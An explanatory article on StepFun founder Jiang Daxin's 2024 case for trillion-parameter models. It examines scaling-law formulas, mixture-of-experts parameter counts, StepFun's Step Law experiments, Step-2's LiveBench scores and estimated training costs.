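# Jiang Daxin on scaling laws and StepFun's trillion-parameter Step-2 model

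## Scaling laws, parameter counts and the founding of StepFun

StepFun (阶跃星辰) is a Shanghai company that develops large AI models like those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. Jiang Daxin, a computer scientist who had spent sixteen years at Microsoft, founded it in April 2023 and still runs its research and daily business. In 2024 Jiang argued that AI models would keep improving as they grew, and that the field needed models with a trillion parameters or more. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. StepFun built a model of this size, called Step-2. Jiang's argument draws on scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to experiments, that describe how a model's prediction error falls as the model, its training data and the amount of calculation grow.

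Jiang earned a doctorate at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2005, taught at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing in March 2007. Pandaily's *Microsoft Global Partner Jiang Daxin Starts A Large-scale Modeling Business* reports that Jiang moved in 2011 to the company's Asian engineering centre, which worked on the Bing search engine and the voice assistant Cortana, and rose there to chief scientist. By the same account, Jiang became a Microsoft vice-president in March 2023, leading a team of more than 400 scientists and engineers working on Bing.

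StepFun was founded the following month. 虎嗅网's *阶跃星辰* (2026), a profile of the company on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the usual explanation for Jiang's abrupt departure. Early in 2023 he reportedly gave Microsoft a ten-page technical document urging it to build its own large model, but Microsoft preferred to keep backing OpenAI. Several of Jiang's first colleagues also came from search or computer vision. Jiao Binxing, who took charge of data, had led Bing's core search team. Zhang Xiangyu, the key figure on algorithms, was a co-author of ResNet, a landmark image-recognition design, and came from the face-recognition company Megvii. Megvii's co-founder Yin Qi helped plan StepFun's strategy from the start and became its chairman in January 2026.

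The company's name alludes to the step function, which outputs 0 until its input reaches a threshold and 1 from there on. Early neural networks used it to decide whether an artificial neuron should fire. The Chinese word also suggests a leap, or faster-than-linear growth, and 虎嗅网 connects it with the faith in scaling then common in the industry. A year after the founding, a StepFun executive still described the company as betting on the scaling law despite the difficulty of obtaining advanced chips, as Chen reported in *Shanghai AI start-up founded by ex-Microsoft engineers bets on ‘scaling law’*. The name is a poor description of the law itself, though, because scaling laws are smooth curves that flatten.

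### The formula

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens. Researchers track progress by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over many tokens, so a lower loss is better. They measure compute, the amount of calculation involved, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

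In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported that loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that the efficient approach was to train very large models on a relatively modest amount of data. Developers followed this advice with GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

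Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind reached a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed much of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training makes smaller and smaller adjustments) for runs of every length, which made the results of short runs look worse than they needed to be. To test their conclusion, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

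The same work gave the formula that people usually have in mind when they speak of "the" scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. A sets its scale, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
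- B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited training data, with B and b playing the same two roles.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected these numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper, fitted the formula again, and found that the published constants matched the points badly. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes, and the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The published fit implied a ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the team's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The corrected fit (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658) brings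 the ratio back to about 20.

Newer formulas have appeared, and the one in *Skaling* (2026) mostly extrapolates better. On one large collection of training runs, its error in predicting the loss of models bigger than those used to fit it was about a third of the older formula's, though the two were nearly level for the most distant predictions. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models far past that ratio to make them cheap to use.

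### From 100 billion to a trillion parameters

The original constants are still good enough to show the shape of the curve. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and is choosing how large a model to train on them.

| Parameters | Size term (A/N^a) | Data term (B/D^b) | Predicted loss | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 0.094 | 1.946 | 6 × 10^23 |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 0.094 | 1.858 | 6 × 10^24 |
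| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 0.094 | 1.818 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 10 trillion | 0.015 | 0.094 | 1.800 | 6 × 10^26 |

Going from 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters lowers the predicted loss from about 1.86 to 1.82. This drop is 0.040, compared with 0.088 for the previous tenfold step and 0.018 for the next. Under the power law, multiplying the parameter count N by ten always multiplies the size term by 10^(−0.34), or about 0.46. Each step therefore takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less than half as much. Because the formula has predicted these diminishing returns from the beginning, someone who says the scaling laws still hold and someone who complains of shrinking gains may both be right. The formula also has no value of N at which extra parameters stop lowering the predicted loss.

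At a trillion parameters, the data term is 0.094, nearly three times the size term. Making the model infinitely large would lower the loss by only another 0.034 on the same text, whereas training on ten times as much text would lower it by 0.045. The model is short of data, with 10 tokens per parameter, half the rule-of-thumb ratio.

How far the data term dominates depends on the fitted constants. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the predicted loss still falls by 0.04, from about 1.93 to 1.89, but the data term is only 0.037 and the size term is 0.032, so the two are nearly balanced. Both fits therefore show a diminishing return from size, but the claim that data has become the main obstacle at this scale depends much more on which fit is used. Both fits are also extrapolated a long way. The largest models in the DeepMind experiments had about 16 billion parameters,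 some sixty times fewer than a trillion, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio for the very largest training runs anywhere between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

There are three reasons to think a fall of 0.04 in the loss is not negligible. First, most of the loss is the floor E, which no model can remove, and the loss above that floor drops by about a quarter, from 0.168 to 0.128. Second, small gains per token compound. A fall of 0.04 raises the probability of the correct token by about 4% on (geometric) average, which multiplies the probability of a thousand-token passage by more than 10^17. Third, many tokens are easy for any competent model, so the improvement may be concentrated in the few that require a fact or a step of reasoning.

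On a large sample of web text, Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.667 bits per byte (another way of expressing loss) for Chinchilla and 0.691 for Gopher, a difference of under 4%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The original formula predicts a gap in loss of about 0.06 between the two models, not much larger than the gap between 100 billion and a trillion parameters in the table.

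Chinchilla's results are only partly encouraging for advocates of scale, because the model was smaller than Gopher and its advantage came mainly from more training data. It scored 14 points higher than Gopher in anatomy but 5 points lower in college mathematics. The formula predicts only loss, so developers have to run tests to find out which abilities a given reduction in loss will bring.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

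Everything so far concerns dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. This makes their training compute easy to estimate. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to calculate the adjustments to the parameters takes about 4 more. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Hoffmann and colleagues, who credit the rule to Kaplan and colleagues, compared it with a detailed count for six models and found agreement within about 10%.

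Most of the very large models of recent years have a different design, the mixture of experts (MoE). *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a layer of such a model as having many smaller sub-networks, the experts, instead of a single large block of parameters, and a router that picks a few experts for each token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and they determine how much memory it needs. Its active parameters are those it uses for any one token, and they largely determine how much computation it needs. For an MoE model the rule becomes 6 × active parameters × tokens.

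A model's total and active parameter counts can differ greatly. StepFun's current flagship, Step 5, launched on 1 December 2026, has about 600 billion total parameters and 27 billion active ones, according to *阶跃发布600B参数的Step 5，万亿参数会是国产模型的分水岭吗？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻). Training it should take about a twenty-second of the compute needed to train a dense 600-billion-parameter model on the same text. "A trillion parameters" is therefore a weaker description than it sounds. Google's Switch Transformer and GLaM had both passed a trillion total parameters by the end of 2021, when the largest dense models had just over 500 billion. Step-2 is also an MoE model, so its trillion parameters are a total count.

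It would be a mistake to put such a total into the formula as N, because DeepMind fitted the constants to dense models, for which the two counts are the same. The fit gives no basis for choosing between them when they differ. For a model of Step 5's dimensions and a hypothetical 10 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.82 with the total count and 1.90 with the active one. That gap is nearly twice the improvement from increasing the parameter count from 100 billion to a trillion.

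Researchers have not settled on whether scaling laws for MoE models should use total or active parameters. In the theoretical analysis of *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), the active count takes the place of N in the dense-model law. The experiments in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference* (2026) favor the total count. Across models trained on the same number of tokens, the total count alone predicted the loss fairly well, with a fit of 0.926 where 1 would be perfect, while the fit for the active count alone was 0.641. Adding the number of experts and the number active per token to the total raised the fit to 0.985. The experiments seem the better guide to practice, since the theory gives only an upper bound on a model's error, and a real model may do much better than that. But they support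 a formula with more variables, rather than the old formula with the total count as N. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* proposes a formula with five factors, and its predictions held for models of up to 9 billion total parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Step-2.

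## Jiang's argument for trillion-parameter models

Jiang made his case for very large models in scattered remarks during 2024. Pieced together from what he said in July and September of that year, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's performance rises predictably with scale. In July, Jiang said that OpenAI's successive GPT models and the spending of American technology companies validated the scaling laws.
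2. The rise has not stopped. In the same talk he forecast models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and in September he still spoke of the scaling law continuing.
3. The leading models already have about a trillion parameters. In September, Jiang put GPT-4 at the trillion mark.
4. Therefore a company that wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, must train models of that size. In July, Jiang called a trillion parameters the basic threshold for AGI.

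Each line is close to something Jiang said, but the inference connecting them is a reconstruction. He asserted the threshold in July without giving an argument, and he mentioned GPT-4's size only in September, in an answer about computing power.

### The July 2024 talk

Jiang gave the talk on 6 July 2024, at a side event of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where StepFun was launching Step-2. The Star's *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says startup founder*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, has the fullest account. Jiang said that language models would eventually reach hundreds of trillions of parameters. As evidence that scaling worked, he cited the upgrades of the GPT series and spending by Amazon, Microsoft and Meta on supercomputing centres. He acknowledged that data, people and doubts about return on investment might affect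 the pace. He did not discuss the safety of larger models in the reported parts of this talk or in his other statements from 2024.

The GPT series is evidence that larger models perform better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI published parameter counts for GPT-1 (117 million), GPT-2 (1.5 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion), and each model was clearly better than the one before. But OpenAI also used more text each time, and before releasing ChatGPT it added a stage of training on human feedback. Yang Zhilin, who founded the rival company Moonshot AI, made a related point on stage with Jiang at Alibaba's Apsara Conference in September 2024. According to Geopolitechs' transcript, *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*, Yang said that many recent improvements had come from better data and better post-training (the training that follows pretraining),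 though he expected scaling to continue.

The spending is weaker evidence. It shows what executives at Amazon, Microsoft and Meta believed, and their confidence is some evidence because they had presumably seen private test results. But Amazon and Microsoft also rent computers to customers, all three companies need chips to run their existing products, and none wants to fall behind the others. Any of these motives would justify some of the spending even if making models larger no longer improved them.

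The controlled experiments of Kaplan, Hoffmann and their colleagues provided much better support for the first premise. However, they measured loss, and "performance" in the sense that matters to someone building AGI is less precisely defined.

### StepFun's experiments

StepFun later ran a very large set of its own experiments, and Jiang co-authored the resulting paper. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) looked for a rule that would give the best training settings for a model of any size. It concentrated on the learning rate, which controls how much the training algorithm adjusts the parameters at each step, and the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes between adjustments. Training can become unstable if the learning rate is too high and is slow if it is too low.

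The researchers took seven model sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and five dataset sizes from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. For a given model and dataset they trained many copies from scratch, each with a different pair of settings, and noted which pair gave the lowest loss. Including further checks, they trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total. This took nearly a million hours of computing on H800s, the version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market, at a cost they put at over $1 million. They summarised the results in two formulas, which they call Step Law:

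- best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307
- best batch size, in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Larger models need smaller adjustments, and the best batch size depends on the amount of data but hardly at all on model size.

The researchers left their largest case, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, out of the fitting and trained 120 versions of it as a test. Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best they found, compared with about 0.95% for a rule taken from Kaplan and colleagues. Step Law also worked for mixture-of-experts models, the type StepFun used for its largest model, with an error within 0.5% across 16 configurations.

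None of this shows that gains continue with scale. Step Law compares different ways of training the same model on the same amount of data. It gives the best learning rate for a model of 1 billion parameters and for one of 2 billion, but not how much better the larger model is. It could be accurate even if the larger model were no better.

It is still useful to someone who wants to scale up. A company that can afford only one training run at a trillion parameters cannot find good settings by trial and error. Bad settings can also make scaling look worse than it is. This happened in the short training runs that led to the early advice to favor model size over data.

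However, using the formulas for a trillion-parameter model means extrapolating to a model a thousand times larger than any in the experiments. For a dense model of that size trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.00005 and a batch size of about 15 million tokens.

An outside test that scaled down instead of up gives some reason for caution. In *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of formula to 815 training runs on models of 255,000 to 2 million parameters. The general form held, including the finding that the best batch size does not depend on model size, but the fitted values differed. Step Law's learning rates were typically four times too high, and the best batch size grew with data much faster than Step Law predicts, with an exponent of 0.93 instead of 0.57. Some of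 the difference may come from the set-up, which used simple children's stories and a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens, but it would be surprising if all of it did.

StepFun's follow-up, the second part of *Predictable Scale*, comes closer to supporting the first premise. It proposes a formula, Farseer, that does relate loss to parameters and data and reportedly fits and extrapolates better than the DeepMind formula. Both papers came out in 2025, so Jiang could not have cited them in his 2024 talks, though StepFun may already have known some of the results internally.

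### Gains beyond a trillion parameters

By September 2024 Jiang was less definite about parameters than he had been in July. The week before the Apsara roundtable, OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Jiang told the roundtable that this opened a new direction for scaling. He was sure it would increase the demand for computing power, both in training and in use, because a model that practises on its own attempts can generate unlimited training data.

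Jiang was unsure whether the models themselves had to keep growing. According to Geopolitechs, he mentioned a common belief that returns diminish once a model has passed the trillion-parameter mark, which he assumed GPT-4 had reached. He suggested that reinforcement learning might amplify the benefit of a larger model, and that if it doubled that benefit, the extra parameters could still be worthwhile. Compute is roughly parameters multiplied by data, so if both grew together, the demand for compute would grow as the square. Jiang said that this still needed to be verified.

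This claim is weaker and more careful than the one he made in July, because gains can continue but be too expensive to pursue.

At the low end of the forecast of hundreds of trillions of parameters, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters, trained at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would have a predicted loss of about 1.72 by the original DeepMind constants. A trillion-parameter model trained at the same ratio would have a predicted loss of 1.80. The larger model would therefore remove roughly three quarters of the loss still above the formula's floor, a large improvement if the formula holds at that scale. But it would need 10,000 times as much compute, about 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, and 2,000 trillion training tokens. That is some 130 times the 15 trillion tokens that Li and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3, one of the most heavily trained open models of 2024.

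Jiang gave no date for the forecast in the reported remarks, so it is hard to call it wrong. The forecast would be much easier to fulfil with a mixture-of-experts model, but that model's parameter count would be a poor guide to how much it had been scaled.

### GPT-4's size and the case for counting compute

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's parameter count. People in the field have long repeated figures of a trillion or more, but these come from leaks and guesswork. *A Metaphysical Look at Sparsely-Gated Mixture of Experts*, a blog essay, says its understanding of GPT-4's architecture rests only on speculative public reports. Jiang may well have had better information, or may have been repeating what everyone in the industry assumed. Either way, outsiders have no public evidence they can use to check the premise that the leading models already had a trillion parameters.

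If GPT-4 has a trillion parameters and is, as rumoured, a mixture of experts, the total would not measure its compute, because the model would use only some of its parameters for each token. Switch-C, the largest version of Google's Switch Transformer, is an extreme case. It had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts, but sent each token to just one expert. It trained four times as fast as T5-XXL, a dense Google model with 11 billion parameters.

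Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, built a general argument on this distinction in an essay posted in August 2026. This account follows 钛媒体's *从数参数到算算力* (2026), a summary on the Chinese business site TMTPost that is labelled as AI-generated. Tang compared total parameters to a warehouse, whose size limits how much a model can know. How long a chain of reasoning the model can sustain depends more on its effective depth and the parameters active for each token. His example was computer security, where a model may have memorised many known vulnerabilities but still need to keep its reasoning coherent over twenty steps to exploit a new one. On this view, developers should compare models by FLOP and by how they divide it between training and use.

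Tang's best evidence comes from his own company, Zhipu. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model with 753 billion total parameters and 40 billion active ones. Zhipu gave GLM-5.3 an extra month of reinforcement learning and other post-training on long tasks, and its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 53 to 60. The score rose without any added parameters, so parameter count alone doesn't determine a model's performance. The comparison is less informative about whether a larger base model would have helped, because Zhipu held the base fixed. Tang said he chose post-training because it had the most room for improvement at the time, and that he had not ruled out a larger base.

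钛媒体 adds an older comparison between a small Switch model and a dense model that used the same compute per token. The Switch model, which had more total parameters, scored 6.2 points higher on a trivia test but 2.7 points lower on science questions that require several steps of reasoning. The article concludes that extra parameters improve memory but not depth of thought. This seems too strong, because the Switch model also scored 6.7 points higher on Winogrande, which the article counts as a knowledge test but which researchers designed to measure common-sense reasoning. The article also reports a more relevant 2025 result by Roberts and colleagues, who found that memory tasks benefited more from parameters and reasoning tasks more from data.

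StepFun's own staff did not always equate scaling with parameters. Chen reported that in June 2024 Zhu Yibo, the company's head of systems, listed the essentials for pursuing the scaling law as computing power, systems, data and algorithms, a list that does not include parameters.

### From GPT-4's size to a threshold for AGI

The conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series* (2024) quotes Jiang as saying that "the scale of trillion parameters is the basic threshold for achieving AGI". The three premises do not establish this, even if all are true. GPT-4 was not AGI, and the size of one company's best model in 2023 does not show that a smaller model could never do better, especially since Chinchilla had already outperformed a model four times its size.

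The scaling laws' curves are smooth, so they don't show a threshold either. A defender could argue that abilities sometimes appear quite suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, so there may be a threshold in what a model can do. But locating it would require testing models on either side, and nobody had an AGI to test in 2024.

It is also unclear which parameters the number refers to. If it means total parameters, a developer can meet the requirement by adding experts that are inactive most of the time, as in Switch-C. If it means active parameters, or those of a dense model, the requirement is far harder to meet, and Step-2 might not meet it.

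A more modest conclusion is easier to defend. A new company trying to match GPT-4 in 2024 did not know which of OpenAI's choices had mattered most, so copying the size that insiders believed GPT-4 to have was a reasonable bet. Building such a model would also teach the company's engineers things they could not learn from a smaller one. But this argument is about catching up with a competitor, and it weakens once competitors find cheaper ways to get the same results.

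### Multimodal models and the three stages

Jiang thought that AGI would require both scale and multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. In the statement where he gave the threshold, he called "multi-modal fusion" equally indispensable and multimodal models the only way to AGI. At the side event he said that multimodality was crucial for building a world model. Such a model forms an internal representation of its surroundings from visual and other data. It could use this to predict what will happen next, for example that a cup pushed off a table will fall.

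The route Jiang described starts with separate models for different kinds of data. At the roundtable he cited OpenAI's earlier products, which included one model for understanding pictures, others for generating pictures and video, and others for audio. The next step is to combine them, as OpenAI had begun to do in May 2024 with GPT-4o. He argued that the physical world is multimodal, so a model that takes in several kinds of data at once can simulate it better.

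The next step, which Jiang considered unsolved, was for one model to both understand and generate images and video. Language models already did both with text, but developers still mostly used separate models to interpret and create visual material, and GPT-4o could not generate video. Jiang expected a model that combined the two abilities to become a true multimodal world model, which could make long videos and serve as a robot's brain.

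Jiang also divided progress towards AGI into three stages, a scheme that StepFun dates to early 2024. In Geopolitechs' transcript he matched each stage with a recent product:

- Simulating the world, where his example was GPT-4o.
- Exploring the world, where it was version 12 of Tesla's driving software, which turns input from a car's sensors directly into control of the car.
- Inducing the world, which the transcript translates as "summarizing". The sense is of inductive reasoning, or working out general rules from particular cases. His example was o1, because it could try several approaches to a problem, notice its mistakes and start again. Jiang thought that GPT-4, by contrast, could break a problem into steps but followed a single line through them.

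This scheme does not include parameter count. Of its three examples, Tesla's software is included because it links sensing directly to acting, and o1 because it uses reinforcement learning, rather than because of their size. A trillion parameters could still be necessary for all three stages, which is presumably what Jiang meant by a basic threshold, but he gave no argument that any particular stage required it.

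A year later, when StepFun launched its next main model, Step 3, in July 2025, Jiang said that reasoning models had brought marked gains in performance, but asked whether better performance meant greater value. 李 (2025), in *阶跃星辰发布新一代基模Step 3 将面向全球开源*, reports him as answering that StepFun had to go back to what customers needed and start from real uses.

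## Building Step-1 and Step-2: results, compute, data and money

StepFun presented its first models on 23 March 2024, at a developers' conference in Shanghai, less than a year after its founding. Step-1 was a language model with about 100 billion parameters, and Step-1V was a multimodal model of about the same size. Jiang also previewed Step-2, a model with a trillion parameters. In a report on the computer industry, the brokerage Guosen Securities (2024) lists all three models and describes only Step-2 as a mixture of experts.

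StepFun fully launched Step-2 on 6 July, at the event where Jiang gave his talk on scaling. It also launched a newer multimodal model, Step-1.5V, and an image generator, Step-1X, that day. The news report *Chinese AI Unicorn Stepfun Secures $100 Million in New Funding Round* (zhangxinyue, 2024) calls Step-2 the first trillion-parameter language model from a Chinese start-up.

Step-2 has ten times as many parameters as Step-1, but the computation may have grown much less. If Step-1 was dense, a Step-2 with 100 billion active parameters would have needed the same computation per token. Press reports of the two launches give neither Step-2's active parameter count nor the number of tokens StepFun trained it on, and the company does not appear to have issued a technical report. StepFun has been more open about later models. The abstract of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, gives 196 billion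 total parameters and 11 billion active ones.

Step-2's trillion-parameter count is slightly uncertain. In a transcript of a talk from July 2026, StepFun's head of systems, Zhu Yibo, calls the model "near-trillion". The transcript contains errors, so this may be one of them, or Zhu may have been more exact than the marketing. The difference hardly matters for the model's quality, since the original DeepMind formula predicts a loss only about 0.001 higher for a dense model with 900 billion parameters than for one with a trillion. It would matter more to anyone who treats a trillion as a threshold.

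### Step-2 on LiveBench

The best outside measure of Step-2 is its November 2024 result on LiveBench, a test designed to stop models from scoring well by memorising answers. Developers train models on much of the internet, including many published exam questions, so a high score on an old test may show only that a model has seen the answers. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) therefore drew LiveBench's questions from recent mathematics competitions, news articles and datasets, and planned to replace about a sixth of them each month. Every question has a definite right answer that a program can check.

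There were 1,000 questions at the time, in six categories. One task gives the model clues about a row of people and asks for the hobby of one of them. Another asks it to put the shuffled sentences of a film synopsis back in order, and a third to correct the misspellings in a scientific abstract while leaving everything else alone. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Overall | Instruction following | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Language | Data analysis |
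|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 64.7 | 74.6 | 50.8 | 62.9 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 64.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version (Anthropic) | 58.5 | 69.3 | 67.1 | 51.3 | 56.7 | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| Step-2 | 55.1 | 79.9 | 46.9 | 48.9 | 55.5 | 44.5 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 51.1 | 72.8 | 43.8 | 40.5 | 52.8 | 43.2 | 53.5 |
| Dracarys2 72B (Abacus.AI) | 50.1 | 65.2 | 56.6 | 50.6 | 45.8 | 33.5 | 49.1 |

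According to 虎嗅网, Step-2 ranked first in China and fifth in the world. White and colleagues' published results place it seventh, but the models above it include two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two of an experimental Gemini model. Counting each pair as one model makes Step-2 fifth, which may explain the figure. No other Chinese company has a model in their top 15. zhangxinyue says Step-2 topped the ranking on 19 November, but that can't be right, because o1-preview was almost ten points ahead.

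Step-2's exact rank on LiveBench is partly luck. With 1,000 questions, a score of about 55% has a margin of error of roughly three points either way, and seven of the other models in the top 15 were within three points of Step-2. The score is also hard to compare with later ones because the questions change. LiveBench had grown from 18 tasks to 21 and gained a seventh category by the time of *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims to state-of-the-art results.

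This was still a strong result for a company nineteen months old, but it is much weaker evidence that the trillion parameters were responsible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not published the sizes of the models above Step-2, so the ranking can't show whether bigger models did better. Among the models whose sizes are known, size and score are only loosely related. Dracarys2, with 72 billion parameters, is about a fourteenth the size of Step-2 and finished five points behind it overall, but beat it by nearly ten points in coding and by a little in mathematics.

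About half of Step-2's overall lead over Dracarys2 comes from instruction following, where the model has to write about a news article while obeying rules such as a word limit. Developers teach this skill mostly after pretraining, with examples and feedback, so Step-2's high score there may reflect StepFun's post-training more than the model's size.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Llama is dense, and training 405 billion parameters on some 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. To use as much compute on the same amount of text, Step-2 would have needed some 400 billion active parameters, unusually many for a mixture of experts. So StepFun may well have beaten Meta with less compute. The reason could be Step-2's extra total parameters, better data or better post-training. To find out, StepFun would have had to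 train a smaller model on the same text in the same way and test both.

### Compute and a worked cost

Zhu listed four essentials for scaling in June 2024, and computing power looked the hardest for a Chinese company to obtain. The United States had restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and in October 2023 it extended the ban to the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. When reporters asked Zhu about the restrictions, he called the challenges "manageable" and, as Chen noted, did not elaborate.

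A very large model needs many chips even before it processes any text. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store both the parameter and the running averages used to calculate its adjustments. A trillion parameters then take up 16 terabytes, enough to fill 200 H800s with 80 gigabytes each. A mixture of experts needs as much memory as a dense model of the same total size.

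These chips also have to work together. Each processes part of the batch or part of the model and exchanges results with the others many times a minute, so a few thousand chips in one place are far more useful for training than the same number scattered over a country. StepFun built its own machine room early, which 虎嗅网 lists among the decisions that the company got right and few of its competitors did. One engineer who joined in December 2023 came from a large internet company that had plenty of chips but had divided them among its departments, so that getting a few thousand for a single project could take months of negotiation. By June 2024 StepFun was also developing a computing centre in Shanghai, which it expected to be among China's leading AI facilities. Neither account gives the number of chips.

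To get some idea of how many it needed, suppose a company trains a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. These figures are illustrative, not Step-2's real ones.

1. By the usual rule, the training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of an H800's top speed. The rest goes on waiting for data and for other chips. The run takes 1.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 4.2 million chip-hours.
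3. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $8 million.

A dense model with a trillion parameters would need ten times as much of everything.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar cost calculation for a real model, DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024. According to Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大* (2026), the full training run took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. A more recent model, *LongCat-2.0*, has more total parameters than the example but fewer active ones. Its developers trained it entirely on specialised AI chips, which they describe as an alternative hardware platform.

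| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, mixture of experts | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 4.2 million | $8 million |
| Illustration, dense | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 42 million | $83 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.788 million | $5.576 million |
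| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | about 48 billion | over 35 trillion | over 1.0 × 10^25 | "millions" | not given |

The training compute in the last two rows is an estimate from the same rule. For DeepSeek-V3, this estimate implies about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations per chip per second, so the speed in the example is a little high. At DeepSeek's speed, the mixture-of-experts model would cost about $10 million to train.

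These numbers make Zhu's "manageable" more believable. With 2,000 chips, the mixture of experts in the example would take about 87 days to train, which is feasible for a start-up with its own machine room. The dense model would take nearly two and a half years. StepFun could therefore reach a trillion parameters under the chip restrictions largely because it chose a mixture of experts.

Bills like DeepSeek's cover one successful run at an assumed rental price, not the full cost of producing a model. They leave out salaries, data collection and cleaning, failed runs, and the smaller experiments a company uses to decide how to set up the big run. StepFun's own experiments on learning rates and batch sizes used nearly a million H800-hours, almost a quarter of the total in the example.

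A company that owns its chips also has to pay for them before it trains anything. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,000 chips cost $60 million, excluding the building, the network and the electricity. The company can reuse the chips for later models, so only part of that amount should be counted as the cost of the first. After training, the company also has to pay to run the model for its users, and that cost grows with every message they send.

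### Training data and the consumer apps

When Jiang listed what might slow scaling, he named the availability of data first. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a dense trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens, a third more than Meta used for Llama 3. The worry had become common in China by the following spring. Xinmin Weekly (2025) cites experts who thought real-world training text was running out, and describes synthetic data, which AI models produce from real text, as the industry's main response. Liu Pengfei, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, considered synthetic data the most central issue in training the next generation of models. Kupasi (库帕思), a Shanghai company dedicated to assembling training data, opened in March 2024 and later promised 300 scarce datasets within three years.

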